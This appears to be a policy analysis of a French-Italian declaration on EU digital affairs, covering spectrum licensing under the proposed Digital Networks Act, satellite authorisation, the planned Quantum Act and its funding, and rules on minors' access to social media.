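Mobile phones, radio stations and satellites communicate by radio, and two transmitters using the same frequency in the same area can interfere with each other. Governments prevent this by issuing spectrum licences, which give the holder the right to use a band of frequencies, usually in one country and for a fixed number of years. The licences normally carry conditions, such as a duty to cover nearly all villages by a certain date. Regulators often auction them, and Italy raised about €6.5 billion from its 2018 auction of 5G frequencies.

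A national mobile network needs both low frequencies, which reach far into the countryside and through walls, and high ones, which carry more data over shorter distances. Because useful frequencies are scarce, whoever licenses them largely decides how many mobile networks a country has. The proposed Digital Networks Act (DNA) would give the Commission a share of that power, which Urso and Le Hénanff want to keep national.

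### What the Commission wants to change

The proposal has 210 articles and 416 recitals (introductory paragraphs giving the reasons for a law), according to Cullen International's *The DNA explained* (2026). The table compares the parts most relevant to the declaration with current law, a 2018 directive called the European Electronic Communications Code.

| Subject | DNA articles | Present rule | Proposed rule |
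|---|---|---|---|
| Length of licences | 24 | For mobile broadband, at least 15 years plus an extension, normally making 20 | No end date by default; otherwise at least 40 years for mobile broadband |
| Renewal | 25 | The national regulator decides | Automatic if the holder asks, unless the regulator refuses at least five years before expiry |
| Checks on national awards | 31 and 32 | Voluntary review by other countries' regulators | Compulsory EU procedure, with a Commission veto |
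| Permission to operate | 9 to 11 | Each country sets its own conditions from an EU list | A single passport: one notification and one set of conditions |
| Satellites | 36 and 39 to 45 | National licences | A single authorisation at EU level |

Licences now normally last 15 to 25 years, according to Handford in *Weekly wrap*. Governments may already grant longer or unlimited ones, but few do. A licence without an end date would still be open to review, though no more than once every 20 years for mobile broadband, and a regulator could withdraw it as a last resort.

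Automatic renewal would also apply to existing licences that expire seven years or more after the law takes effect. If the DNA took effect in 2028, this would include the 5G licences Italy sold in 2018, which run until the end of 2037. The Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC, 2026) calls this "hugely problematic". It argues that operators would have bid differently if they had known their licences would in effect never end, and that other companies could reasonably have expected a new auction.

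The veto would cover national decisions on frequencies for mobile broadband. A regulator that planned an auction with special conditions would first send its draft to the Commission, which could require the regulator to change or withdraw it. In *Europe’s DNA*, the GSMA, the mobile industry's association, hopes the procedure will foster cooperation "without centralising authority", which is hard to reconcile with a veto.

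The single passport is less controversial in principle. *Digital Networks Act (DNA)* (Eckhardt and Kotowski, 2026) explains that an operator would notify one national regulator, which would have a week to confirm. The operator could then start business in every member state it had listed. The Commission calculates that a company active in all 27 states may currently face up to 1,053 national conditions. The passport would not include spectrum, so a French company could use it to sell internet access in Italy over rented lines but would still need an Italian spectrum licence to build a mobile network there.

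### The argument for national licensing

Urso and Le Hénanff start from the claim that telecoms markets are "inherently local" because population density, terrain, demand and subsidies differ from place to place. This is largely true. A mast in the Alps serves the valley below it and costs much more per customer than one in Milan.

The ministers infer that a company gains few "significant synergies" from operating across Europe, although it may find new customers outside a mature home market. Vodafone's sale of its Spanish and Italian businesses in 2024 gives them some support, since it would be hard to explain if common ownership had saved the company a great deal. But an operator in ten countries can buy equipment in larger quantities, write one billing system and run much of its network software from shared data centres. The ministers also take the present rules as given. If every country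 awards different frequencies at different times and on different terms, a company will save less by operating in several of them, so the small savings are partly a result of the national rules that the ministers are defending.

They next argue, in paragraph 16, that the EU should harmonise further only where there is an economic reason. They accept that satellite services meet this test because such services are profitable only over large areas. They want decisions to stay with national governments in all other sectors, and for licences even in the satellite sector.

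Local geography is a good reason for national coverage duties and for auctions designed around the companies already in the market. It is a weaker reason for national rules on how long a licence lasts, since equipment wears out at about the same rate in Lyon as in Turin. The EU already sets a minimum term, and the ministers do not object to it.

France and Italy make a better argument in paragraph 14, where they warn that the DNA could make it harder for governments to adapt their "national digital planning policies". In 2018, for example, the French government extended several of the operators' licences by ten years without a new auction, and in return the operators promised to build thousands of sites in badly covered areas. A government that had already granted unlimited licences could not offer such an extension. It could still impose new duties when it reviewed a licence, but it would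 need the legal power to do so and would probably face a court case.

Urso and Le Hénanff are less convincing on alliances between operators. In paragraphs 12 and 13 they support such alliances, including Franco-Italian ones, and complain that the Commission does nothing about the obstacles, but they don't name any. The complaint is too broad, because the single passport would remove one obstacle for companies that want to sell services abroad together. It is fairer if the ministers mean joint research, which they also mention. In 2021 Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica, TIM and Vodafone agreed to develop Open RAN, a design in which mobile equipment from different makers works together. They did not need common licences for this, which supports the ministers' view that cooperation can go ahead without spectrum reform, but also suggests that the obstacles are not very high.

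### Draghi's advice and the case for longer licences

The ministers rely on Draghi's report for their account of Europe's digital lag, but on telecoms he recommended nearly the opposite of what they want. He called for common EU rules on spectrum licensing and coordinated auction designs to help operators grow. He also wanted fewer detailed national rules imposed in advance, and competition authorities to define telecoms markets at EU level when they judge mergers. He saw the national character of the markets as a large part of the problem.

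The European Commission uses Draghi's report to support its proposal. The German text, *Verordnung über digitale Netze* (2026), refers to Draghi and to Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, who wrote a report on the single market in the same year as Draghi's. Both men found that the telecoms market was still fragmented and that operators faced obstacles to expanding abroad. The Commission adds that differing national requirements raise costs and delay new technology.

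Draghi counted 34 groups of mobile network operators in the EU, against three in the United States and four in China. The comparison is a little misleading, because a customer in Rome chooses among four networks and a customer in Chicago among three, which is much the same. But Europe lacks companies that operate on the scale of the American ones. Whether this matters depends on how much larger companies would save, and Draghi and the two ministers disagree about that.

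Supporters of unlimited licences also say that operators will invest more if they know they can keep their frequencies. The Commission expects longer licences and renewal by default to make the market more predictable, according to The Star's *European telcos to get unlimited radio spectrum under EU draft law* (2026). Telefónica, the Spanish operator, makes the same case in *Why Spectrum rules in the DNA matter for Europe’s Digital Future* and calls the spectrum proposals some of the most ambitious of recent years.

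A simple calculation suggests that the effect on a new licence would be limited. Suppose a licence earns its holder €100 million a year and the interest rate is 7 per cent. In today's money, 20 years of earnings are worth about €1.06 billion, 40 years €1.33 billion and an endless stream €1.43 billion. The years after the twentieth therefore provide about a quarter of the value, and those after the fortieth only 7 per cent. (This also means that the 40-year minimum is hardly an exception to the rule of unlimited licences, since it is worth nearly as much.)

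A licence's approaching expiry deters investment more than its initial length does. An operator in year 16 of a 20-year licence may well put off buying equipment that takes eight years to pay for itself. A government can deal with this by deciding early whether to renew, without giving up the end date.

BEREC cites a 2023 study by the consultancy Charles River Associates for Ofcom, the regulator in the United Kingdom, where mobile licences have no end date. The study found no robust evidence that longer licences lead operators to invest more or improve their service. This weakens the Commission's case but does not refute it, because unlimited licences are rare and the data are limited. BEREC also denies that Europe's networks are in poor condition. It puts 5G coverage at 94.3 per cent of the population, expects it to reach 100 per cent in 2027, and finds mobile broadband cheaper than in the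 United States or South Korea. It concedes that Europe has been slow to introduce standalone 5G, which does not rely on older 4G equipment, but blames weak demand and technical difficulties.

Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since unlimited licences would give the operators a valuable asset and the national regulators that make up BEREC would lose some of their power. The Ofcom study is probably the best evidence in the dispute because it comes from a country that already has the system the Commission wants.

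### Three operators and a newcomer

Urso and Le Hénanff warn that unlimited licences "could significantly affect competition", but they do not explain how. Suppose a country has three mobile operators, each earning €300 million a year, and a fourth company wants to enter. Competition would lower prices and reduce each incumbent's earnings by €70 million, to €230 million. The newcomer would earn only €60 million before paying for frequencies, so each incumbent would have reason to outbid it for them. The example is plausible, since three of France's four network operators made a joint offer for most of the fourth, SFR, in October 2025.

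Under 20-year licences, the frequencies return to the state at the end of the term and the regulator can hold a new auction. The newcomer would probably lose an ordinary auction, because it could pay at most €60 million a year for a block of frequencies, while any incumbent would pay up to €70 million just to keep it out. The regulator therefore has to reserve a block for new companies or limit how much each operator may hold. It can do so without taking anything away from the old licence holders, because their licences have expired.

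Under unlimited licences, the newcomer has to buy frequencies from a future rival. That rival would want at least €70 million a year to make up for the extra competition, plus something for the frequencies themselves, but the newcomer can offer at most €60 million. No sale takes place, although customers would have gained from one. The regulator could step in at the 20-year review, but it would have to take frequencies from a company that was using them, after a full market analysis under Article 32 and with a possible Commission veto. The company would almost certainly go to court.

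A 40-year licence would not help the newcomer much more. The regulator would have to refuse renewal by year 35, and under Article 25 it could hold a new award only if companies without frequencies in that band showed credible demand. The newcomer would therefore have to prove in year 35 that it had a sound plan for year 40. BEREC expects this rule to invite speculation and tactical claims. It also points out that the rule would ignore demand from small operators that already have some frequencies in the band and need more to compete.

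The Commission's proposed safeguards would let regulators make an operator share or give up frequencies it does not use, and require incumbents to rent network capacity to other companies. Renting would let a newcomer sell mobile service without frequencies of its own, but the newcomer would depend on a competitor for both quality and cost. An incumbent can also avoid losing frequencies by using them lightly.

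Iliad's entry into the French and Italian mobile markets complicates the ministers' argument. The French group launched its mobile brand, Free, in France in 2012 after the state offered a fourth licence. It entered Italy in 2018 with frequencies that two merging operators had to give up. Prices fell sharply in both countries, and neither entry depended on an incumbent's licence expiring. The DNA would still allow regulators to use new frequency bands and merger conditions. Unlimited licences would therefore make entry harder but not impossible, and regulators would mainly lose a regular date at which they can correct a market that has become too concentrated.

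### The 12-month limit on interference

The ministers question the 12-month limit for ending harmful interference (Article 14 of the DNA), citing the complexity of cross-border coordination. They do not mention that Italy has caused one of Europe's longest disputes over such interference.

Italy's constitutional court ended the state monopoly on local broadcasting in 1976. Thousands of private stations went on air, many of them on frequencies that international plans had given to neighbouring countries. Croatia, France, Malta, Slovenia and Switzerland have complained that Italian transmitters interfered with their broadcasts. The regulations board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio, has been dealing with the matter for about two decades. Italy largely solved the problem for television by paying local broadcasters to give up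 channels and then reorganising the band to make room for 5G, a process completed in 2022. It has made much less progress with FM radio.

EU law already requires member states to avoid this kind of harm. Under Article 28 of the current code, each country must organise its use of radio so that its neighbours can use harmonised spectrum, the bands for which the EU has set common technical conditions. If countries cannot settle a dispute, the Commission may impose a solution at the request of an affected state.

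Suppose an FM station on the Italian coast interferes with a Slovenian one. Engineers first have to confirm the source. The Italian authorities then have to find another frequency in a crowded band or order the station to reduce its power, which would lose it some listeners. The owner, who may have used the frequency since the 1980s, can challenge the order in court. Twelve months would be tight for this, though it should be enough for two mobile operators who only need to adjust their antennas.

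The ministers are therefore partly right about the timetable, but "technical complexity" explains only a small part of Italy's record. Engineers have known for years which transmitters cause trouble. Successive Italian governments have found it hard to close popular stations or pay for their removal, and a deadline would help prevent such delays. A reasonable compromise would give a country 12 months to adopt a binding plan and more time to carry it out, with the Commission monitoring progress.

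It is uncertain how far Article 14 would apply to Italian radio. FM frequencies are not harmonised spectrum under the present code, so a rule limited to harmonised bands would not address most of the problem. But the European Commission defines harmful interference in the proposal as a danger to safety services or a serious disturbance of any lawful radio service, which would include Slovenian FM. BEREC complains that several of the DNA's spectrum provisions are broad enough to cover every use of radio. Italy therefore has an obvious interest in a longer limit. France's interest is less clear, since it is one of the countries that complained, and it may have accepted the paragraph as a favour to Italy.

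### Satellites and the 2 GHz band

A satellite in low orbit passes over dozens of countries in an hour, so it makes little sense for 27 EU countries to decide separately which satellite company may use a frequency. The Commission proposes a single EU-level authorisation covering satellite networks, services and the frequencies they need, according to *The Digital Networks Act*, a summary by the law firm CMS. Urso and Le Hénanff support common enforcement of minimum requirements and, where frequencies are scarce, a common procedure for choosing operators, but they insist that national governments should issue the licences.

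The ministers give no reason for this last condition, which is hard to reconcile with their view that satellite markets work only on a large scale. The Radio Spectrum Policy Group (RSPG), in which senior national officials advise the EU institutions, gave some reasons six weeks later in an opinion that the Irish regulator, ComReg (2026), has republished. Satellite ground stations can disturb nearby military radio, radio telescopes and mobile networks, and the officials who coordinate the stations need information that governments keep secret. The group also fears that member states would lose their own voice in international negotiations. These are sensible arguments for national control over ground stations, but they are weaker for the satellite's signal, which covers many countries at once.

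The EU has already tried the system that the ministers recommend. It reserved the 2 GHz band (1980–2010 and 2170–2200 MHz) for satellites that communicate with mobile devices. In 2009 the Commission selected two companies, Inmarsat and Solaris Mobile, for the whole EU, and each member state then had to authorise them on its own territory. Their rights last until May 2027. The common selection worked, but member states issued authorisations at different times and charged different fees, and services developed slowly. The companies' own technical and commercial difficulties probably caused more of the delay than the authorisations did.

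The Council took a position on the 2 GHz band on 1 December 2026, less than six months before the existing rights to the band expire. Under paragraph 16, the result matches the declaration if member states still grant the rights after the common selection. If the Commission or an EU agency grants them, the result breaches the only firm limit that the ministers set on satellites.

The DNA would also affect IRIS², a constellation of about 290 satellites that the EU is building for secure government and commercial communications. The Commission says that the DNA complements its support for the project. France and Germany recognised the "crucial role" of IRIS² in a joint statement of 17 July, published by the German Federal Chancellor (2026). A single authorisation would make it easier for IRIS² to operate in every member state. It would equally help a foreign competitor that met the conditions,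 such as the American company SpaceX, which operates Starlink.

National licensing may appeal to France and Italy partly because it lets them make different choices about competitors to the EU's planned IRIS² satellite network, such as SpaceX. The French state is the largest shareholder in Eutelsat, one of the companies building IRIS², while the Italian government discussed buying secure communications from SpaceX in early 2025. A common EU decision would have forced the two governments to settle a disagreement that the declaration lets them avoid.

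### Support from regulators and other governments

By the summer, others had joined the ministers in objecting to the proposal. On 16 June the RSPG wrote that it saw "little to no basis" for making licences of unlimited duration the default. It also opposed the Commission's veto and thought that the DNA would add bureaucracy, although one of the law's aims was simplification. BEREC criticised the proposal in more detail on 23 June. The same day a leading member of the European Parliament said that unlimited licences could entrench the established operators and harm smaller companies, according to Newman (2026), in *EU plan for unlimited spectrum licenses questioned by key lawmaker*. Unlimited duration was the most disputed part of the proposal at an expert discussion described in PolicyTracker's *Weekly Wrap Special*.

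BEREC proposes to keep the 20-year minimum and leave renewal to national regulators. After 20 years, they could put some or all of the frequencies up for sale again or renew the licences with new duties. BEREC's guidance would replace the Commission's veto. This would preserve most of what the ministers want and still give operators some idea of what to expect.

BEREC goes too far when it says that unlimited licences and automatic renewals amount to "expropriation" of a public resource. A government can charge more for an unlimited licence at auction, or collect an annual fee for as long as the operator uses the frequencies. The word better fits licences that operators have already bought for a fixed period, which the DNA would extend without a new auction.

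ComReg, the Irish regulator, welcomed both opinions on 13 July and quoted paragraph 14 of the declaration in full. This is the clearest sign that anyone outside France and Italy has used the text, but a modest one, because ComReg already shared the ministers' view and devoted most of its notice to the two expert bodies. The RSPG's opinion is also not entirely independent support for the ministers, since French and Italian officials belong to the group.

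Support in the Council matters more. When telecoms ministers discussed the DNA on 9 June, Germany opposed any change in who controls spectrum, and Croatia, Spain, the Netherlands, Estonia, France, Austria, Hungary and Slovenia also defended national powers, according to Pisonero Hernández's *EU countries want to simplify “single passport” provided for by DNA*. Those nine states are more than enough to block the law. Pisonero Hernández does not mention Italy, although Urso had signed the declaration five weeks earlier.

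The governments' resistance also long predates the declaration. In 2016 the Commission proposed a minimum 25-year term for mobile broadband licences. Governments bargained this down to the current 15 years plus an extension, and kept the review of national awards voluntary. France and Italy would very probably have found allies against the DNA without the declaration.

The progress report in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Networks Act* (2026) shows that by June officials had discussed spectrum in presentations and a workshop, but had not yet gone through the articles on it one by one. They had gone through the articles on the single passport, and worried that companies might choose the most lenient regulator and that it would be unclear which country should enforce the rules. Michał Kobosko, a Polish liberal, leads the work on the proposal in the Parliament.

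In April, the presidents of the Commission and the Parliament and the president of Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, put the DNA on a list of priorities. In mid-July, ComReg still knew of no precise timetable. The DNA does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If the Council treats it as it treated the 2016 proposal, the most likely result is a somewhat longer minimum term, renewal that regulators can still refuse, and no veto. France and Italy could accept that result without contradicting the declaration.

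## Quantum technology and the planned Quantum Act

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of single atoms, electrons and particles of light to calculate, communicate and measure. In paragraph 18 of the declaration, the only one on the subject, Urso and Le Hénanff promise to cooperate on the European Quantum Strategy of July 2025. They also want the planned Quantum Act to provide a regulatory framework, "adequate funding" and a quicker path from the laboratory to industry. The Commission's proposal for the Act, presented more than six months later on 25 November 2026, contains extensive regulation but no budget.

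### Computing, communication and sensing

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. Fully describing 140 qubits could take about 10⁴² numbers, far more than any ordinary computer could store. But a measurement gives only one answer, so programmers have to arrange the calculation so that the wrong answers tend to cancel out. They know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem, such as simulating molecules and factoring very large numbers, so a quantum computer would be no better than a laptop at ordinary tasks like running a spreadsheet.

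Qubits are also fragile, and a little heat or a stray magnetic field can cause errors. Engineers can correct the errors by combining many physical qubits into one reliable qubit, so a useful machine may need far more physical qubits than its calculation seems to require.

In quantum communication, two parties typically share an encryption key by sending single particles of light. An eavesdropper has to measure the particles, which changes them in a way the two parties can detect. The method needs special equipment and works poorly over long fibres. The French and German cybersecurity agencies and two others said in 2024 that it suited only niche uses.

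Quantum sensors exploit the fragility of quantum states. Atoms in these sensors react to tiny changes in gravity or acceleration, which makes the measurements very precise. A ship or aircraft could use such a sensor to track its position when an enemy jams satellite signals. In June 2026 the EU's supercomputing body opened a competition to develop these navigation systems (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

Governments' main strategic worry about quantum technology is encryption. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets relies on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring large numbers. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, and a foreign intelligence service can record encrypted messages today in the hope of reading them later. The usual defence is post-quantum cryptography, a set of new encryption methods that run on ordinary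 computers and that their designers expect to withstand quantum attacks. The European Parliament's research briefing *Quantum act* (2026) describes quantum technology as both an aid and a threat to the EU's sovereignty because it has military as well as civilian uses.

### A proposal five months late

The Commission had planned to release the Act in the second quarter of 2026, according to the European Parliament's legislative tracking page, *Quantum Act*. Urso and Le Hénanff may therefore have expected a text within weeks of signing. The release was delayed, and in early November The European Post's *Quantum Chip Makers Await The EU Quantum Act Due On 18 November* (2026) gave the date as 18 November, a week too early. By early December the proposal was at the start of the legislative process, and neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position.

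The European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* lists three pillars: excellent research, practical use of quantum technology, and secure systems and supplies. To deliver them, a Quantum Europe Framework Initiative would bring EU and national programmes together around shared priorities. EuroHPC would run the initiative. HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatták az uniós Quantum Act tervezetét* (2026) reports that a separate EU body would remain responsible for quantum chips.

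The Commission has chosen an organisational model close to the most ambitious option the Parliament's researchers described. Member states could no longer plan their programmes entirely on their own. This would probably be harder for France, which has spent years building up its own companies, than for Italy, which has fewer to protect.

### Who may sell to the state

The proposal meets the ministers' call for a regulatory framework, and its rule on public purchasing may go further than they intended. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*, public bodies could buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control, or from partners that the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries. A company would not count as EU-controlled if a government, company or citizen from outside the EU controlled it. The rule would also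 cover subcontractors, and the Commission could reserve some critical parts for EU-controlled suppliers. Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026) describes the rule more mildly, as favouring European suppliers in certain public contracts, so its reach may depend on how the Parliament and the Council interpret the details.

Such a condition for bidding is hard to reconcile with the "gradual" preference that Urso and Le Hénanff wanted in May, but it is easier to defend for quantum computers than for cloud services. Few public bodies depend on a foreign quantum computer today, so the rule would disrupt little. Public laboratories are such important early customers that their orders could keep a young company in business. A security exception under trade law should also be easier to claim for a technology that might one day break codes.

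The limits on components are riskier. Cécile Perrault of the industry group QuIC called the proposal "great" at a conference in Dublin on 30 November, but warned against restricting critical components (Stanciuc, 2026, *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference*). Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation pointed out that Europe does not produce several quantum materials at all. Many quantum computers need helium-3, a rare gas, for cooling. Most of the supply has come from the American and Russian nuclear weapons programmes, and an EU rule cannot quickly create a European source.

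The control test could also make it harder for European quantum companies to raise money, and they already struggle to find investors in Europe. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, led a €100 million funding round for the French quantum company Pasqal in 2023. A minority stake would not normally give an investor control, but a start-up that hopes to sell to European governments would have to be careful about how much foreign capital it accepts.

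### Funding without a budget

The Act does not yet meet the ministers' second demand. Spending would depend on the EU's next long-term budget and the rules of the relevant programmes, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026). Belfiore had already reported in September, in *Quantum Act européen* (2026), that the Commission planned no dedicated budget and wanted the sector to consolidate.

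The €50 billion figure often mentioned with the Act refers to the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which the Commission wants to set up with the European Investment Bank, member states and private investors. According to GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026), the Commission hopes the fund will reach that size, and quantum companies would share it with other industries. The fund would buy shares in companies, so it could help a start-up build a factory but would not pay for university research.

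France and Italy have more influence over EU funding than over most EU laws, because the Council must agree on the long-term budget unanimously. Either government could insist on money for quantum technology in return for its vote. But both have high public debt and paid more into the EU budget than they received, at least until the recovery funds, so they may find it harder to provide adequate funding than to ask for it.

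### From the laboratory to a customer

The proposal addresses the ministers' third demand, faster transfer to industry. Companies could get engineering help, equipment and training at a small number of innovation hubs, and every member state would have at least one acceleration centre. The Commission could also designate market-ready projects as strategic, which would ease their access to EU funding. Shared test facilities and a first public customer may help a small company more than the equity fund, because a start-up with no sales has trouble convincing investors.

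EuroHPC already runs a competition that offers such support on a small scale. *16 European Startups Selected for the Quantum Grand Challenge* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) lists the winners of the first phase, including Alice & Bob, a French company whose type of qubit is meant to reduce errors. Each of the 16 start-ups may receive up to €300,000 over four months, for a maximum total of €4.8 million. They will use the money to draw up technical and financial plans, test their existing prototypes and look for possible uses. This is a sensible way to compare 16 candidates, but building a large quantum computer costs hundreds of millions, so the competition will matter only if the later phases are much bigger.

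### Strong research and cautious investors

The ministers assume that Europe has excellent quantum research and needs to turn it into products. The claim about research is well supported. The strategy of July 2025 ranked the EU first in the world for scientific publications on quantum technology, although only third for patents. Publication counts are a crude measure because they combine 27 countries and count a minor paper the same as a major one. But Europe has also turned research into companies and has about a third of the world's quantum firms.

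The public money is there too. Stanciuc gives these figures from the proposal and the Commission's presentation of it:

| Measure | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Public quantum funding announced | €8.6 billion | €5.3 billion |
| Money raised by quantum start-ups in 2025 | €1.1 billion | About €7 billion |
| Share of global private funding | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |

The last two rows do not quite agree. One implies that American companies raise about six times as much as European ones, and the other implies ten times as much. They may cover different years or count investments differently. If EU companies are a third of the world's total and attract 5 per cent of private funding, the average EU company receives about a tenth as much as the average company elsewhere.

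A few very large deals explain part of this. PsiQuantum and Quantinuum, both based in the United States, together raised about $1.6 billion in September 2025, more than all EU quantum start-ups raised that year. So the median American start-up may be less far ahead than the totals suggest. But a company that wants to build a large machine needs a deal of that size, and European companies rarely get one.

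Investment is also a poor measure of industrial use, which was the ministers' concern. In both America and Europe, most customers for quantum computers are still research centres or companies running experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the Dublin conference that the sector's global value should exceed €150 billion by 2040. That forecast is very uncertain because it looks 14 years ahead in a market with few paying customers. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the ministers made, which is that Europe is good at starting quantum companies but poor at financing their growth.

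### A French quantum computer in Bologna

The clearest example of Franco-Italian cooperation is SOL, a quantum computer that Pasqal built for CINECA, the computing centre in Bologna that runs the Leonardo supercomputer. Pasqal grew out of the Institut d'Optique near Paris in 2019, and one of its founders, Alain Aspect, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2022. SOL has at least 140 qubits, each of which is a neutral atom held in a grid by lasers.

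For now, SOL works in analogue mode. Users arrange its atoms to behave like something they want to study, such as a magnetic material, and observe the result. A digital quantum computer instead carries out a sequence of instructions and can in principle run any quantum program. Pasqal is due to add some digital functions to SOL in 2027.

EuroHPC JU's *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA* (2026) gives SOL's cost as €13 million, half from EuroHPC and half from Italy's research ministry. The ministry's half came from Italy's recovery plan, which the EU finances, so very little of the money was purely Italian. Pasqal won the contract in March 2025 after an open tender, and officials inaugurated SOL on 11 June 2026. Engineers were still calibrating it then and expected to open it to users by autumn. It is unclear whether they met that date.

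France's EuroHPC quantum computer, Lucy, is in a computing centre south of Paris. Le Hénanff inaugurated it on 14 April 2026, three weeks before she signed the declaration (GENCI, *Digital sovereignty*). The French company Quandela built Lucy with a German partner, attocube. It uses particles of light as its 12 qubits (CEA, *Quandela delivers Lucy, the most advanced photonic quantum computer worldwide*, 2025). In Italy, CINECA has installed a second quantum computer from the Finnish company IQM (Aliperto, *Supercomputer, si allarga l'ecosistema integrato di Leonardo*, 2026). A machine from the North American company D-Wave opened in Como in October (Federica Meta, *Volta B1, inaugurato a Como il computer quantistico da 4.400 qubit*, 2026).

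| Machine | Maker's base | Type | Qubits | Inaugurated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy, near Paris | France | Photonic, digital | 12 | April 2026 |
| SOL, Bologna | France | Neutral atoms, analogue | At least 140 | June 2026 |
| Radiance 54, Bologna | Finland | Superconducting, digital | 54 | June 2026 |
| Volta B1, Como | North America | Superconducting annealer | Over 4,400 | October 2026 |

The qubit counts are a poor guide to which machine is best. An annealer such as Volta B1 searches for good solutions to optimisation problems, like routing delivery vans, but cannot run general quantum programs. Lucy can, but it has only 12 qubits, so a laptop could simulate anything it does. It is useful mainly for learning how to program and connect such machines.

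Volta B1 also shows that Italy does not limit itself to European suppliers. Alessio Butti, who signed the Berlin declaration on digital sovereignty for Italy, welcomed the machine as a new opportunity for Italian research and business. Under the proposed Act, a public body probably could not buy such a machine unless the EU approved its maker's home country as a partner.

SOL is a success for cooperation, but it did not result from the May declaration, which came more than a year after the contract. It is also not especially Franco-Italian, since CINECA's partners in the consortium are a Slovenian network and a German research centre, and Pasqal had already supplied similar machines to centres in France and Germany. The closest institutional link is a project led by the French agency GENCI to make the European machines work together for their users. It has 30 partners in 17 countries, according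 to CINECA's *EuroQCS italy*.

### Two national programmes

France started earlier and has spent much more. In January 2021, President Macron announced a national quantum strategy worth €1.8 billion over five years. The state was to provide about €1 billion, and the EU and private investors most of the rest. The government later added a programme worth up to €500 million in which five French start-ups, including Pasqal, Quandela and Alice & Bob, compete to build a large-scale quantum computer. Seventeen days after the signing in Paris, Macron and several ministers attended a forum on computing, quantum technology and semiconductors at the centre that houses Lucy (CEA, 2026).

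Italy published its strategy only in July 2025, without a comparable budget. Its largest quantum research programme, the National Quantum Science and Technology Institute, received about €116 million from the recovery plan. The two sums cover different things, but the French state appears to have committed several times as much as the Italian one. Italy is stronger in quantum communication, where its national metrology institute operates a fibre network of roughly 1,800 kilometres that runs the length of the country.

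The two governments therefore want adequate EU funding for different reasons. Italy needs it to replace the recovery money, which runs out in 2026. France already has companies with machines to sell, and would gain most if public laboratories in other countries had EU money that they could spend only on European suppliers. SOL was a purchase of this kind. If Italy wanted to be more than a customer, its government could ask for part of the development or production to take place in Italy, but the declaration contains no such provision.

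At Antibes, the two governments promised a dialogue between scientists (paragraph 33) but named no participants, budget or date for a first meeting. Neither appears to have announced a meeting by early December. French and Italian researchers can already apply for time on each other's EuroHPC machines, so the dialogue would make little difference unless it led to something more, such as joint grants.

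## Protecting minors online

In the last chapter of the declaration, Urso and Le Hénanff ask for more EU control, although they resisted it for telecoms. In paragraph 27 they call for "an ambitious and harmonised approach" to protecting minors, with an EU digital age of majority and reliable age checks by online platforms. The checks should collect only the data they need and use it for nothing else. The ministers do not specify the age or explain what children below it would be unable to do.

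In paragraph 26, France and Italy ask for consistent enforcement of the EU's existing rules. In paragraph 28, they promise a "harmonised European signage system" and the exchange of good practice, but they do not describe the system. The signs might resemble the PEGI labels that show a recommended age on video games across most of Europe. A common symbol could show users why a site requests proof of age and what information the site will get from it. Neither government appears to have published a design by early December 2026.

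### Consent, permission and prohibition

People use "digital age of majority" for at least three rules. One sets the age at which children can consent to the use of their personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, that age is 16, but each member state can choose a lower one, down to 13. France chose 15 and Italy 14. A younger child can still have an online account if a parent consents, or if the company relies on a legal ground other than consent.

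Another rule requires children under a certain age to get a parent's permission to open an account. France passed such a law in 2023 for children under 15, but it never took effect because it conflicted with EU law. The strictest rule is a ban that applies even if a parent consents.

| Rule | France | Italy | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own consent to data use | From 15 | From 14 | From 16, or lower if a state chooses |
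| Account through a parent | No rule in force | Ages 13 to 15, in a pending amendment | Ages 13 and 14, in a Commission proposal |
| No account | Under 15, in a ban that the constitutional court struck down | Under 13, in the same amendment | Under 13, in the same proposal |

The French ban would have kept a 14-year-old off Instagram. The Italian amendment would let her use it through her mother's account. The Commission's proposal would too, but only for an hour a day. She could open her own account at 15 under the French and EU texts, and at 16 under the Italian one. The two governments agree that there should be a common age, but their own legislation differs on the age and the kind of limit.

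### The Commission's proposal

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced in July that the EU would set a minimum age for using social media without supervision. SC Media's *EU proposes minimum age for unsupervised social media use* (2026) reports that she was acting on the advice of an expert panel, which wanted children under 13 to have only limited access, with a parent supervising.

The Commission presented the resulting regulation, the EU KIDS Act, on 17 September. Children under 13 could not have accounts, though parents could let them watch suitable videos through a special tool on an adult's device. Those aged 13 and 14 could use only "mini accounts" that a parent creates, with limits on contacts and screen time (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Most large platforms already exclude children under 13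 in their terms of use, so the main change for that age group would be age checks.

The proposal also covers the design of services that minors use. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), it would restrict infinite scrolling and notifications during sleeping hours, make minors' profiles private by default, and turn off AI companions for minors by default. The largest platforms would have to show that their services are safe for children, and companies could be fined up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

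### A French ban and an Italian amendment

On 21 July 2026, without waiting for the Commission, the French parliament passed a law banning children under 15 from social media, with exceptions for services such as online encyclopedias. The ban would have applied to new accounts from 1 September and to existing ones from January 2027. Deputies from two left-wing parties challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. La France Insoumise (2026) based its challenge on the freedom to use online services and speak on them, while Socialistes et apparentés (2026) stressed that they fully shared the law's aims.

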